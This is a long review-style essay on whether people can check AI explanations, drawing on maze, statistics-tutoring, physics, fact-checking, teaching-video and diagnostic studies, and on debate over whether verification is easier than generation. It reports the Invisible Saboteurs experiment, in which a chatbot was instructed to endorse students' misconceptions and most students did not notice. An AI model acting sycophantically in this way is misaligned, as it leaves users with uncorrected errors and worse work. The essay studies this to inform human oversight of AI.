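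Participants in Study 4 also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. Study 5 measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose repeatedly between doing a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits, and the lower offer rose or fell depending on their choices. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written moves. In the medium mazes, 19 credits were worth just under two cents.

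Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort and benefits of each option, so an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough compared with doing the task alone or accepting the answer. When checking takes about as much effort as doing the task, they predict that people will sometimes skip the check, and that an explanation will make no difference to how many errors they accept. Premise 2 of the argument that AI explanations help only those who already know describes this situation. The written moves come closest to testing the prediction, and the result agrees with it. However, the researchers inferred the effort of checking from people's choices and report no checking times, so the experiments can't show how many minutes a highlighted path saves.

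They also made errors unusually visible. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall, and anyone who followed the line closely enough would see it. Wrong explanations elsewhere seldom break a rule so plainly. Before turning to mazes, the same researchers had tried the experiment with questions about Wikipedia text, highlighting the answer in either one paragraph or five. They saw no large effect and stopped early. They think the task was too easy, since many participants reported skimming the text for keywords. That explanation is reasonable, but it came after the result. It also suggests that Fok and Weld's condition is not enough by itself, because a highlighted answer is easy to verify but saves little work if the reader could have found it just as easily.

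### What makes ordinary explanations costly to check

Few AI explanations are as easy to check as a line drawn through a maze. Helena Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that are much easier to check than the task is to do by hand.

Ma gives the most detailed account of what makes scientific papers laborious to check. A checker has to trace claims to their evidence and assumptions, and keep track of limitations and contradictions that qualify the main claims. Ma argues that most of the work is in judging validity, meaning whether the evidence and reasoning support the claims. A reviewer can often form a first impression of novelty and importance from an abstract and a figure, but judging validity requires following the argument through. Ma doesn't measure how long each part takes. Several of these difficulties also arise in much shorter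 texts.

One reason some explanations take longer to check is that their evidence is scattered. A paper may state its main claim in slightly different words in the abstract, results and conclusion, while the supporting evidence is in an appendix or in someone else's work. A chatbot's answer is shorter, but its evidence is usually outside the answer. The highlighted sentence about Einstein is quick to check because one trusted passage is enough to settle the question. If an answer combines findings from eight papers, the reader has to find the relevant passage in each one and decide whether the papers use the same words to mean the same thing.

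Causal claims can take a lot of work to check even when every source is at hand. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli. Anyone can recommend it in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits people in general. A comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), a post by the AI safety researcher Wentworth, describes a similar problem with a paper reporting that the protein FoxO mediates inflammation during skull surgery. A reader could look for suspicious statistics or clumsily invented data, but couldn't tell from the paper alone whether the result was right. Checking a chatbot's explanation against such a paper can show that the chatbot reported it correctly, but it doesn't make the causal claim any more certain.

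Omissions are hard to rule out for the same reason that it is hard to prove a graph can't be coloured. One forgotten condition, like the t-test's unstated assumption, shows that an explanation is incomplete, but there is rarely a short proof that nothing is missing. The highlighted film review misled by omission, but the omission was easier to find because the missing words were on the same page.

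Some steps support a conclusion only together. Ma's own argument, for example, is that the filters of science have weakened because plausible papers used to be hard to produce, are now easy to produce, and have not become comparably easier to check. None of these three premises supports the conclusion alone, since the argument is about the ratio between the effort of producing a paper and the effort of checking it. A reader who confirms each premise separately still has to check that the conclusion follows and that the premises are compatible, for instance that a word keeps its meaning from one to the next. This work can grow faster than the text. An explanation with 20 statements contains 190 pairs that might conflict, and some conflicts appear only among three or four statements taken together.

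### Is checking generally easier than producing?

AI safety researchers have argued about whether checking work is generally easier than doing it, because they want to know whether people can give difficult work to AI systems and still judge the results. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the safety researcher Jan Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation. He says people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but can much more easily judge whether a possible bug is real when a second AI system points it out.

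John Wentworth argues against the general principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong. He thinks the intuition behind it comes from a biased sample, because computer scientists tend to have in mind the class of problems called NP. This class, which includes graph colouring, is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so the claim that checking is easier than solving within it is nearly circular. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

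Several commenters object that this comparison is unfair, because the producer picks one program while the checker has to handle all of them. In practice, the checker could send back any program that doesn't obviously halt and ask for one that comes with a proof. Another commenter suggests a better example. Anyone can multiply two prime numbers, but confirming that a large number is the product of exactly two primes is very hard without factoring it. This difficulty also goes away if the producer supplies the two primes as a certificate. Both examples suggest that how hard an answer is to check depends on what the producer supplies with it.

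One reply contains an argument that bears on premise 2. For a fixed yes-or-no question, checking an answer never has to be harder than finding one, because the checker can ignore what she received and solve the problem herself. Checking an explanation can be harder than finding the answer, because solving the problem herself would leave the chatbot's reasons untested, and those reasons may involve material she would never have used. A comment under Wentworth's 2024 post explains that a producer can stay within the part of a field she understands, while a checker has to deal with whatever the producer chose. So premise 2 may understate the work of checking for a reader who needs the reasons as well as the answer.

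In the longest exchange under the 2022 post, one commenter notes that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort the fraud required. Wentworth answers that this is true only because nobody expects reviewers or investigators to catch everything, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error carried the death penalty. The commenter replies that nobody would feel competent to write a paper under that rule either, and that a decent chance of catching errors is enough for delegating work to AI.

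Much of this disagreement is about what share of errors each side expects a checker to catch. If a modest share is enough, checking often takes less work than producing, and everyday experience supports the commenter. If the share must be close to 100%, the checker has to establish that no error remains, and for most texts no certificate exists for that. Leike's second AI system narrows the difference, because it can turn a hidden bug into a claim that a person can confirm. But as another commenter points out, confirming one bug after another never shows that none remain.

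In the 2024 post, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to this question. He says Christiano believes that verifying solutions is generally easy, and so expects people to be able to delegate even safety research to AI systems. Wentworth believes that if he researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find it bad in ways he had never noticed, because buyers don't know what to pay attention to. He gives no count of such cases. A commenter objects that Christiano claims only that, for many tasks, evaluating a result of a given quality takes less work than producing it. The refrigerator doesn't contradict that claim, since a buyer who overlooks its faults could hardly have built a better one.

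The refrigerator example shows that checking something can take less work than producing it and still miss what matters most, as when a newcomer overlooks the assumption behind the t-test. Christiano's comparison still holds in such cases, but the newcomer can't use it to decide whether to rely on the explanation.

Wei's essay treats the gap between the effort of solving and the effort of checking as a property of each task. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. A layperson can see that Instagram's pages load and its buttons respond, but not whether the site protects its users' passwords, so some of Wei's examples overstate how easy checking is, including his claim that any layperson can quickly verify that such a website works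 properly. He observes, more usefully, that preparation can widen the gap. A competition problem in mathematics becomes trivial to check with an answer key, and code becomes much easier to check with good tests, just as a formal proof does with software that verifies every step. Someone has to do this preparation, and it is most worthwhile when many people will check many answers to the same question, so a reader with a one-off question about her own data rarely has an answer key.

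Wei also proposes what he calls verifier's law, that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI systems to do it, because training depends on fast and reliable feedback about which attempts succeeded. If he is right, AI systems will improve fastest on questions whose answers are easy for people to check, and more slowly on the ones that are hardest to check, which are causal claims and questions where the danger is that the answer leaves something out.

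## Whether newcomers notice errors

Newcomers who learn from a chatbot miss most of its mistakes, even when they can consult a textbook. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics that made deliberate factual errors about the topics its users were studying. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems on a site resembling an online course. They could consult the chatbot, an online textbook and a search engine. Each chatbot answer had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports. On average, learners had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an article in Stevens News, from the university where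 Li teaches.

The errors carried over into the learners' own work. Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems among those who encountered none. Learners who had noticed an error probably wouldn't have let it affect their own answers, so it is unlikely that many noticed the errors and just didn't press the button.

The study was quasi-experimental, so who encountered errors was not purely random. Li and colleagues estimated the effects with a statistical model, which can correct only for differences between the groups that the researchers measured. Still, a gap of at least 30 percentage points is hard to explain by unmeasured differences alone. The comparison shows how much harm an error does, but not whether a chatbot that is sometimes wrong is worse than no chatbot.

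The newcomer in the worked example also caught 15% of errors. That figure by itself doesn't establish premise 3, that only someone able to produce an explanation can check it. People may catch few errors because they can't recognise them or because they seldom look for them. If the learners had also reported 15% of the chatbot's correct answers as errors, their $d'$ would be zero, no better than guessing, but if they had reported only 1%, it would be about 1.3, clearly better than guessing.

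### Checking only what conflicts with belief

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people handle chatbot errors, and distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Blanchard and colleagues complain that most experiments measure only reliance, so whether people doubted or checked the answer has to be guessed. Li and colleagues also interviewed and surveyed their participants, whose responses suggest that many never doubted the chatbot's answers. Learners decided whether to check an answer by comparing it with what they already believed. If they saw no conflict, Li told Stevens News, "they felt there was no need to check".

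Checking only the statements that seem wrong works well for an expert. She holds correct beliefs about most of her subject, so an error usually conflicts with one of them. A newcomer often has no belief about the point, so an error has nothing to conflict with. If he has a false belief and the chatbot makes the same mistake, the error seems to confirm it. He may even waste time checking a correct statement because it contradicts his false belief.

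The habit also explains why the textbook and the search engine helped so little. Suppose a learner already knows the right answer on one topic in five and has no opinion on the rest. If she checks only what conflicts with her beliefs, she will catch at most a fifth of the errors, even if she could settle every one with the textbook. Quicker checks would not raise that limit, because she doesn't check the other four topics at all.

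Some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed described the same habit as newcomers to statistics. Blanchard and colleagues cite research which found that, in ordinary conversation, people seldom question whether a cooperative speaker's statement is true unless something prompts them to. A learner halfway through a practice problem wants to finish it, and a fluent answer doesn't prompt her to question what it says.

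Another reason was that some learners, especially those new to a topic, assumed the chatbot knew better and accepted its answers without checking. Those who trusted it less reported errors correctly more often. Distrust may have led them to check, but finding errors may also have made them trust it less.

People with less experience of chatbots and people whose first language wasn't English were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered practice accuracy more among women and among people who had known less statistics beforehand. A learner who already knows how to solve a problem may solve it despite a wrong explanation, even if she misses the error. These group comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because people who differ in language or prior knowledge usually differ in other ways too. Li suggests that teachers introduce chatbots later in a course, when students have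 learned the basics and are preparing for the test.

### When the AI agrees with a mistake

If newcomers check only what contradicts them, they should be worst at noticing errors that confirm their own mistakes. *Am I wrong or is the autograder wrong*, an earlier study of software that grades short written answers, supports this. When the software marked a wrong answer as correct, learning suffered, largely because learners failed to detect the error. Once their answer had passed, they stopped paying attention to the feedback and seemed reluctant to admit that the answer was wrong. When the software marked a correct answer as wrong, learning suffered among survey participants but not among interviewees, who engaged more with the task.

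Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested its effect on 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to repair two programs that trained a model to make predictions. The researchers had planted four conceptual errors in each program, such as training data in which one outcome was ten times as common as the other.

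The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then worked with a chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes. For one program, the chatbot had instructions to support their ideas, right or wrong, while for the other it had no such instructions and tended to correct their misconceptions. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the model's performance with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one, which the researchers could not distinguish from no improvement.

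Seventeen of the 24 students, or 71%, didn't notice that one chatbot was more agreeable than the other. Twelve saw no difference, and five noticed a difference but attributed it to something else, such as formatting or tone. The students rated both chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. One student blamed the poor result with the more agreeable chatbot on having asked it uninformed questions.

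The 71% is not the share of errors missed, because the students compared two chatbots as a whole and nobody had told them to expect a difference. They gave the correcting chatbot higher marks for suggesting alternatives and believed, rightly, that they had improved the model more with it. But most of them didn't trace the difference to the agreeing chatbot's endorsing their mistakes. The experiment was small and the researchers made the agreeing chatbot more sycophantic on purpose, so it shows what sycophancy can do but gives little evidence of how often ordinary chatbots are sycophantic.

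The habit led one student who used the correcting chatbot to a false alarm. The student believed that a model with only six inputs could not overfit, that is, fit its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. The chatbot's correction was right, but the student ignored it and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because of it.

### Students who had taken the course

Engineering students did much better in a survey about solutions to physics problems. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, recruited 38 students who had taken or were taking a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. Each student saw four multiple-choice questions on basic concepts, each with an answer and a brief rationale from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The students had to judge whether each solution was correct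 without using AI tools.

| Question | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics 2 | Correct | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Correct | 26 | 12 |

Overall, the students correctly rejected 92.1% of the wrong solutions and mistakenly rejected 21.1% of the correct ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 2.2. According to one sentence in the paper's results, students were less accurate at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones, but the paper's own figures and discussion section contradict this.

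With only four questions, a single one can skew the results. Twelve of the 16 false alarms came from the second question on electricity and magnetism, so the students may have been unsure about that question rather than especially suspicious of AI. Deutsch and Oca also found that more frequent AI users judged the solutions less accurately, which they describe as weaker detection of errors. But their measure counts all four judgements, and most of the mistakes were rejections of correct solutions. Frequent users may therefore have been too suspicious, although the paper implies that they were too trusting.

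It is also unclear how much of this was checking. A student who has taken mechanics can often answer a basic multiple-choice question in a minute or two and compare her answer with GPT-5.1's without reading the explanation. Deutsch and Oca report no times, so we can't tell from their results whether judging a solution took less work than solving the problem.

### Prior knowledge, instructions and visible errors

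The engineering students knew more about their subject than the statistics learners. They were also told to judge every solution, while the statistics learners had practice problems to finish and a button they could ignore. The engineering students' errors were probably easier to see too, since each was a wrong choice among a few options on a basic question. Because the two studies differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. Other experiments with students help to separate these factors.

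Two physics studies from 2023, when ChatGPT was new, asked students to judge answers on more and less familiar topics. Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, gave 102 students three questions with four answers each. The students thought ChatGPT had written all the answers, but the researchers had written one answer to each question, and only that one was correct and complete. The students rated the correct answer clearly highest on waves and on rolling cylinders, which most of them had met in an exercise a few weeks earlier.

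The third question was why scraps of paper gather in the middle of a glass after someone stirs the water, a fluid dynamics problem that was new to most of the students. One of ChatGPT's answers mentioned buoyancy and a "natural balancing of the currents" without explaining why the scraps move inwards. The students rated it almost as highly as the correct answer. (The paper's abstract says "just as good", but the difference was statistically significant in the paper's own test.) Students who expected to do well in an exam separated good answers from bad ones more clearly on the two easier questions, but not on fluid dynamics. All of the students had been asked to judge the answers, so asking people to judge can't make up for missing knowledge.

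The other study, *Unreflected Acceptance* (Krupp, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), gave 27 students with a background in physics half an hour to solve four problems from a physics olympiad with ChatGPT's help. Among the answers they chose to rate, the students marked 91% of the correct ones as good, but also 57% of the wrong ones. If anything short of "good" counts as a rejection, they caught 43% of the wrong answers and rejected 9% of the correct ones, for a $d'$ of about 1.2. Yet they scored only about one point out of 12 on the problems, while twelve students who used a search engine instead scored just under two.

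So people who could hardly solve these problems could still tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, which is evidence against premise 3. The evidence is weak because the students asked ChatGPT for formulas, summaries and translations as well as whole solutions. If most of the correct answers were replies to such easy requests, the students may have recognised them as correct because they could have produced them themselves.

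People can still miss errors when they know the subject and have been told to look for them. *VArsity* (Talkington and Molzahn, 2025) describes exams in a course on electric power systems for students near the end of their degree. The students had to find, explain and correct the errors in a solution by ChatGPT, so they knew it contained some. In 2023, when the solutions came from GPT-4, most students found the errors. In 2025, the solution came from the newer o1 model and contained three errors. About a quarter of the 30 students found none of them, and just over a third found all three.

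The main error in 2025 was hard to see because the calculations around it were mostly right. The task was to design a circuit that keeps reactive power (power that flows back and forth between a source and a load without doing useful work) low as the load's demand for it varies over a known range. ChatGPT's design brought the source's reactive power to zero at both ends of the range, which left a worst case of 48 volt-amperes in the middle. Moving the two zero points inwards would have halved the worst case to 24. Recalculating each line would not have shown a student that the zero points were badly placed. To notice that, she had to think of a better design, which is much of the work of solving the problem.

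One student solved the problem before reading ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and then didn't know how to go on. Solving a problem independently exposes the AI's error only if the person doesn't make the same mistake.

The problems and the students differed between the two years, so the comparison can't prove that newer models' errors are harder to find, though that is what one would expect if better models stop making the obvious mistakes first. The worked example kept the catch rate fixed while the AI's accuracy improved. If the catch rate falls as well, checking is worthwhile even less often than the example suggests. Talkington and Molzahn add that o3, a later model, did far better on all the problems, so readers of newer solutions may meet fewer errors even if they miss a larger share of them.

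### Errors that announce themselves

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 wrote on 70 students' answers to a mock statistics exam in Munich. The system had the instructors' correct solutions, but 167 pieces of feedback (7%) still contained an error. A newcomer could notice some of these errors but probably not others.

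Some errors were easy to notice. Ten students correctly wrote that households spend an extra 0.3021 euros on holidays for each additional euro of income, but the feedback marked this wrong and gave 30 cents as the right figure. In another case, feedback on a table about cats and dogs included birds and fish. A student needs little statistics to notice that error. Herklotz and colleagues point out, however, that a student who was unsure of the answer might have believed the feedback about the 30 cents.

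Other errors gave no such sign. Eight pieces of feedback confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order (such as school grades), with nominal ones, whose categories have none (such as eye colour). A student new to these terms has no reason to question a well-written sentence that mixes them up. Herklotz and colleagues worry most about such errors, because they can leave a student with a wrong concept and no suspicion of it. The researchers relied on their own judgement about which errors students would notice and did not test it. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of respondents rated the feedback useful, but this doesn't show whether they noticed the errors, since a student who misses an error has no reason to rate the feedback lower.

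The same problem affects studies that ask students which AI errors they have come across. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that computer engineering students most often described errors in coding and other technical topics, and concludes that students spot obvious errors in familiar subjects but miss subtle ones in unfamiliar ones. That fits the experiments, but the students could only describe errors they had noticed. They may also have reported more coding errors because they ask chatbots about code more often.

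Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* that learners detected more logical errors when the chatbot wrote less. Brevity helps less with a false definition that is consistent with the rest of the explanation, because the reader still needs a reason to check another source.

In the Munich exam, the errors also fell mostly on the students least likely to have a reason to doubt the feedback. By the study's figures, about 11% of the feedback on wrong answers contained an error, compared with under 3% of the feedback on correct answers. A student who answered correctly has good grounds for her answer and can check the feedback against it, but one who answered wrongly expects to be contradicted and has little reason to suspect that the correction is wrong too.

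## Whether experts notice errors

Specialists miss many errors too, even in AI reports on questions they chose themselves. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked doctoral students to check reports written by ChatGPT's Deep Research and similar tools. Each student had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author in the relevant field, such as control theory or public health. Each proposed six research questions, received AI reports on them, and picked the three they felt most confident about verifying. The researchers hid test claims in these reports, already knowing whether each was true. Without AI help, the students judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

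The true test claims were narrow statements that their cited sources supported. To make the false ones, the researchers altered real sentences from the reports. In a sentence about antibiotic resistance in soil, they swapped the names of two research teams, so that each got credit for the other's finding. In another, they changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. They changed a third sentence, which had listed persistence as one of several factors in language learners' listening scores, to call it the main one. None of the altered sentences looks odd. The experts had good reason to look for errors, since they knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They also reported high confidence in their verdicts.

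### What the score measures

The researchers aimed for four false test claims to every true one, and the final set had 120 false and 23 true. Someone who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The experts didn't know the mix, so they are unlikely to have adopted that strategy, but because most claims were false, their score mostly reflects how many errors they caught. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues don't report separately how many false claims the experts caught and how many true claims they wrongly rejected. Based on the totals, the experts caught between 53% of the false claims, if they accepted every true claim, and 73%, if they rejected every true claim. Even the lower figure is far above the statistics learners' 15%, although the experts, unlike the learners, had to judge every claim.

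The score also understates how often an expert would be right about an ordinary claim. About 27% of the claims the researchers had not altered turned out to be unsupported. An expert who catches 55% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of true claims would get about 61% of the test claims right, but about 81% of the unaltered ones. The error rate of whole reports is probably lower than 27%, because the researchers favoured claims that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. The test also apparently used only five experts, since it covered 15 reports and each expert had three.

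### Choosing between two argued verdicts

After this first round, the researchers had an AI agent, a language model that could run its own searches, check the same claims. Where its verdict differed from the one on record, it gave reasons and evidence. An expert compared the two verdicts and kept the better-supported one, which became the record for the next round. The experts didn't know how good the agent was, and the researchers had warned them that both sides made mistakes. Over three rounds, each with a stronger agent, accuracy on the test claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

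The published percentages for the first of these audits translate into the following counts.

| Expert's own verdict | Agent's verdict | Test claims | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The agent was right about 104 of the 143 claims (73%), which made it more accurate than the experts' own verdicts. But the experts didn't simply defer to it. They disagreed with it on 63 claims and settled 51 of these correctly. They would have settled 40 correctly by always siding with the agent, and 23 by always keeping their own verdict.

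The study's results count against premise 3, that only someone able to produce an explanation can check it. On 40 claims, the experts had reached the wrong verdict by themselves while the agent had the right one, and on 32 of these they recognised the right verdict once they saw the evidence. Jan Leike expects programmers to do the same when an AI system shows them a suspected bug. But the people in this study were specialists, and a newcomer might not know which of two well-argued verdicts had the better evidence.

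Much of the improvement depended on what the AI found. The 16 claims that both sides got wrong stayed wrong, because nobody rechecked claims the two sides agreed on. Further progress needed an agent that would dispute those claims too. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues also had AI agents audit one another, and a weak agent auditing a strong one did about as well as a strong agent auditing a weak one. They conclude that the result is limited more by the available evidence than by skill in weighing it.

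The disagreement may explain some of the gain, though, because it prompted the experts to look again. No comparison group took a second look without the AI's evidence, so the study can't separate the two effects.

Judging by the reported shares of expert time, experts took about 55% as long to settle a disputed claim as to check a claim for the first time in the first audit, and about 30% as long in the later audits. They already knew the reports by then, so someone who sees the claim and the dispute together should expect to save less time.

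### Noticing an error and correcting it

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether experts would correct an error after it had been made much easier to find. The researchers showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of its five answers were right. In the harsh version, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the 5, and told the rest that an AI system had. The teachers then gave the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

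With the harsh mark, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark when they believed a colleague had set the harsh one, and 1.59 points away when they believed an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimate that the AI label added 0.30 points, or 22%, compared with about 14% before adjustment. With the lenient mark, the averages were 1.93 points for the colleague and 1.81 for the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the lenient mark includes an effect as large as the one for the harsh mark, but a joint analysis of both marks found that the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark more when the mark was harsh.

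The original mark mattered more than the label. It was three points off, and even when it was labelled as a colleague's, teachers corrected only a little over half of the error if the mark was too harsh and about a third if it was too lenient. Some of the remaining error may have been deliberate rather than missed. Several teachers wrote that they take illness or learning difficulties into account when they mark, so some may have chosen to give more than 2 for one right answer. Such habits can't explain the effect of the label, because the researchers assigned it at random.

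It is less clear why teachers deferred to the harsh AI. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the AI seeming more competent when it was strict. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that account. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying the marks they gave.

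*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured noticing errors and correcting them separately. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's score and reasons for each quality, recorded how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had told participants to verify the AI's scores, but not that some had been changed as part of the study. The analysis covers 26 of these planted errors, each at least two points from the AI's original score.

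If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the AI's sound scores, for a $d'$ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and only 55% of the four-point errors, even though a four-point error turns the best possible score into the worst or the reverse. They may have missed errors partly because teaching quality is hard to score. The experts' own blind scores agreed only moderately with one another, so a planted error may sometimes have matched an expert's opinion.

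The experts rarely changed their own scores. They revised 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a sound AI score. Keeping one's own score is usually the right response to an AI error, so the 21% figure doesn't show that they failed to act on what they noticed. The 17% figure is more worrying, because the experts' blind scores were off by 0.87 points on average and they mostly kept them when the AI's were better. After they saw the AI's genuine scores, their average error on those items fell to 0.73, but this may partly reflect practice, since no group rescored the videos without the AI.

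In this experiment, an expert who noticed an AI error could keep her own score. The Greek teachers, like people who review AI output at work, started with an existing mark, so any error they noticed but didn't correct stayed in place.

### When the AI is right more often than the expert

Correcting an AI system can also make the result worse. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), a diagnostic system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. Both diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

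The comparison doesn't show how the system would compare with the doctors who usually see such patients. Park Jeong-min (2026), of the Korean news site iNews24, reports TechCrunch's objection that hospitals normally give cases this hard to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that a simulation can't establish whether patients would do better. But epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's much older o1 model also outperformed physicians, including on real emergency cases.

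The physicians' figures are for working without the system, so estimating how they would do when reviewing its diagnoses requires assumptions. Suppose physicians who are right 36% of the time on their own review the AI's diagnoses in 1,000 hard cases, of which 830 are right and 170 are wrong. If they catch errors and raise false alarms at the same rates as the experts who scored the videos, they override 83 correct diagnoses and 75 wrong ones. If they then diagnose those 158 patients at their usual accuracy, they get 57 right, where the AI had 83 right. Overall accuracy falls from 83% to about 80%.

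By the inequality from the worked example, these physicians would have to catch errors at nearly nine times their false-alarm rate for their overrides to help. For the emergency cases, the required ratio is about 4.5, very close to what the video experts achieved, so overrides at that ratio would make almost no difference.

Overrides raise accuracy only if the expert is right more often than the AI on the cases she overrides, but she doesn't have to be more accurate overall. In the first audit of the research reports, the specialists had been clearly less accurate than the agent when working alone. They overrode the agent's verdict on 27 test claims and were right on 19 of them, while the agent was right on eight. Their overrides therefore raised the number of correct verdicts from the agent's 104 to 115.

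Accuracy also depends on what happens after the physicians reject a diagnosis. If they sent the 158 cases they doubted to a specialist who was right 80% of the time, overall accuracy would rise to about 87%, even with no improvement in how well they judged the AI's diagnoses. An expert who doubts an AI that is more accurate than she is may therefore do better to ask for another opinion than to substitute her own.

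Radiologists who could consult an AI system did not achieve what the specialists in the audit did. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays. They saw the X-rays alone or with an AI system's estimated probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the participants, but seeing the predictions did not improve the participants' diagnoses on average.

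The average includes both gains and losses. The AI's predictions helped when the system was very confident and when the radiologist was unsure, but did harm when the system was uncertain and when the radiologist was confident. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading although both came from the same image. In the researchers' model, the first mistake only reduces the benefit of AI advice. The second can make the advice harmful, because a radiologist who counts the same shadow twice becomes too sure of what it means.

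The clinical history, by contrast, improved diagnoses. It contained the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the scan, none of which the AI had. The radiologists could therefore add useful information, but they combined it badly with the AI's prediction. The researchers calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. The earlier fact-checking experiment gave similar evidence. Experienced tutors have also overridden correct AI advice.

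The audit probably worked better partly because the agent gave its evidence. A specialist could open the cited paper and check whether it supported the agent's claim, whereas a radiologist given a probability of 70% has nothing to inspect. That fits Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the answer. But the two tasks differ in many other ways. For example, specialists can often settle what a paper found by checking the literature, while many chest conditions have no definitive test.

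### Volume, attention and narrow expertise

Even when experts can inspect the evidence for a claim, doing so takes time. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of expert work, including audits, to build a set of 944 claims. That is at least 25 minutes per claim, and a single deep research report can contain hundreds. At the same rate, an expert would need over three working weeks to check a report with 300 claims. The researchers found it impractical to check every claim, so they sampled those that mattered most or looked most doubtful. They calculated that auditing a random half of the disputes in each round would have given 85.3% accuracy after three rounds, compared with 90.9% for auditing them all.

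In a pilot study for the project, people checking claims concentrated well on the first few but did worse as these long sessions went on. In the same pilot, a specialist in training language models by trial and error worked more slowly and made more mistakes when checking a report on models that look up documents before answering, although both topics belong to the same small field. Senior researchers often knew the details of recent papers less well than current doctoral students did, so the study team recruited the students. The team gives no figures for these observations, so the size of each effect is unknown.

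Experts can miss errors in subjects they don't know well. The narration in one of the teaching videos placed DNA copying in prophase I, an early stage of the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but the copying happens before that division begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The experts had teaching experience, but the videos covered biology, physics, mathematics and computer science, and few people know all four well. The AI detected the mistake. Dong and colleagues count up to 16 cases in which the AI may have caught something that the experts as a group missed, although some of these may just be differences of opinion.

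Asking a second expert may not help much if that person knows the topic less well. In the pilot for the research reports, second checkers from a slightly different speciality often deferred to the first checker. The two then agreed more often without being right more often, so the verdicts looked more reliable than they were.

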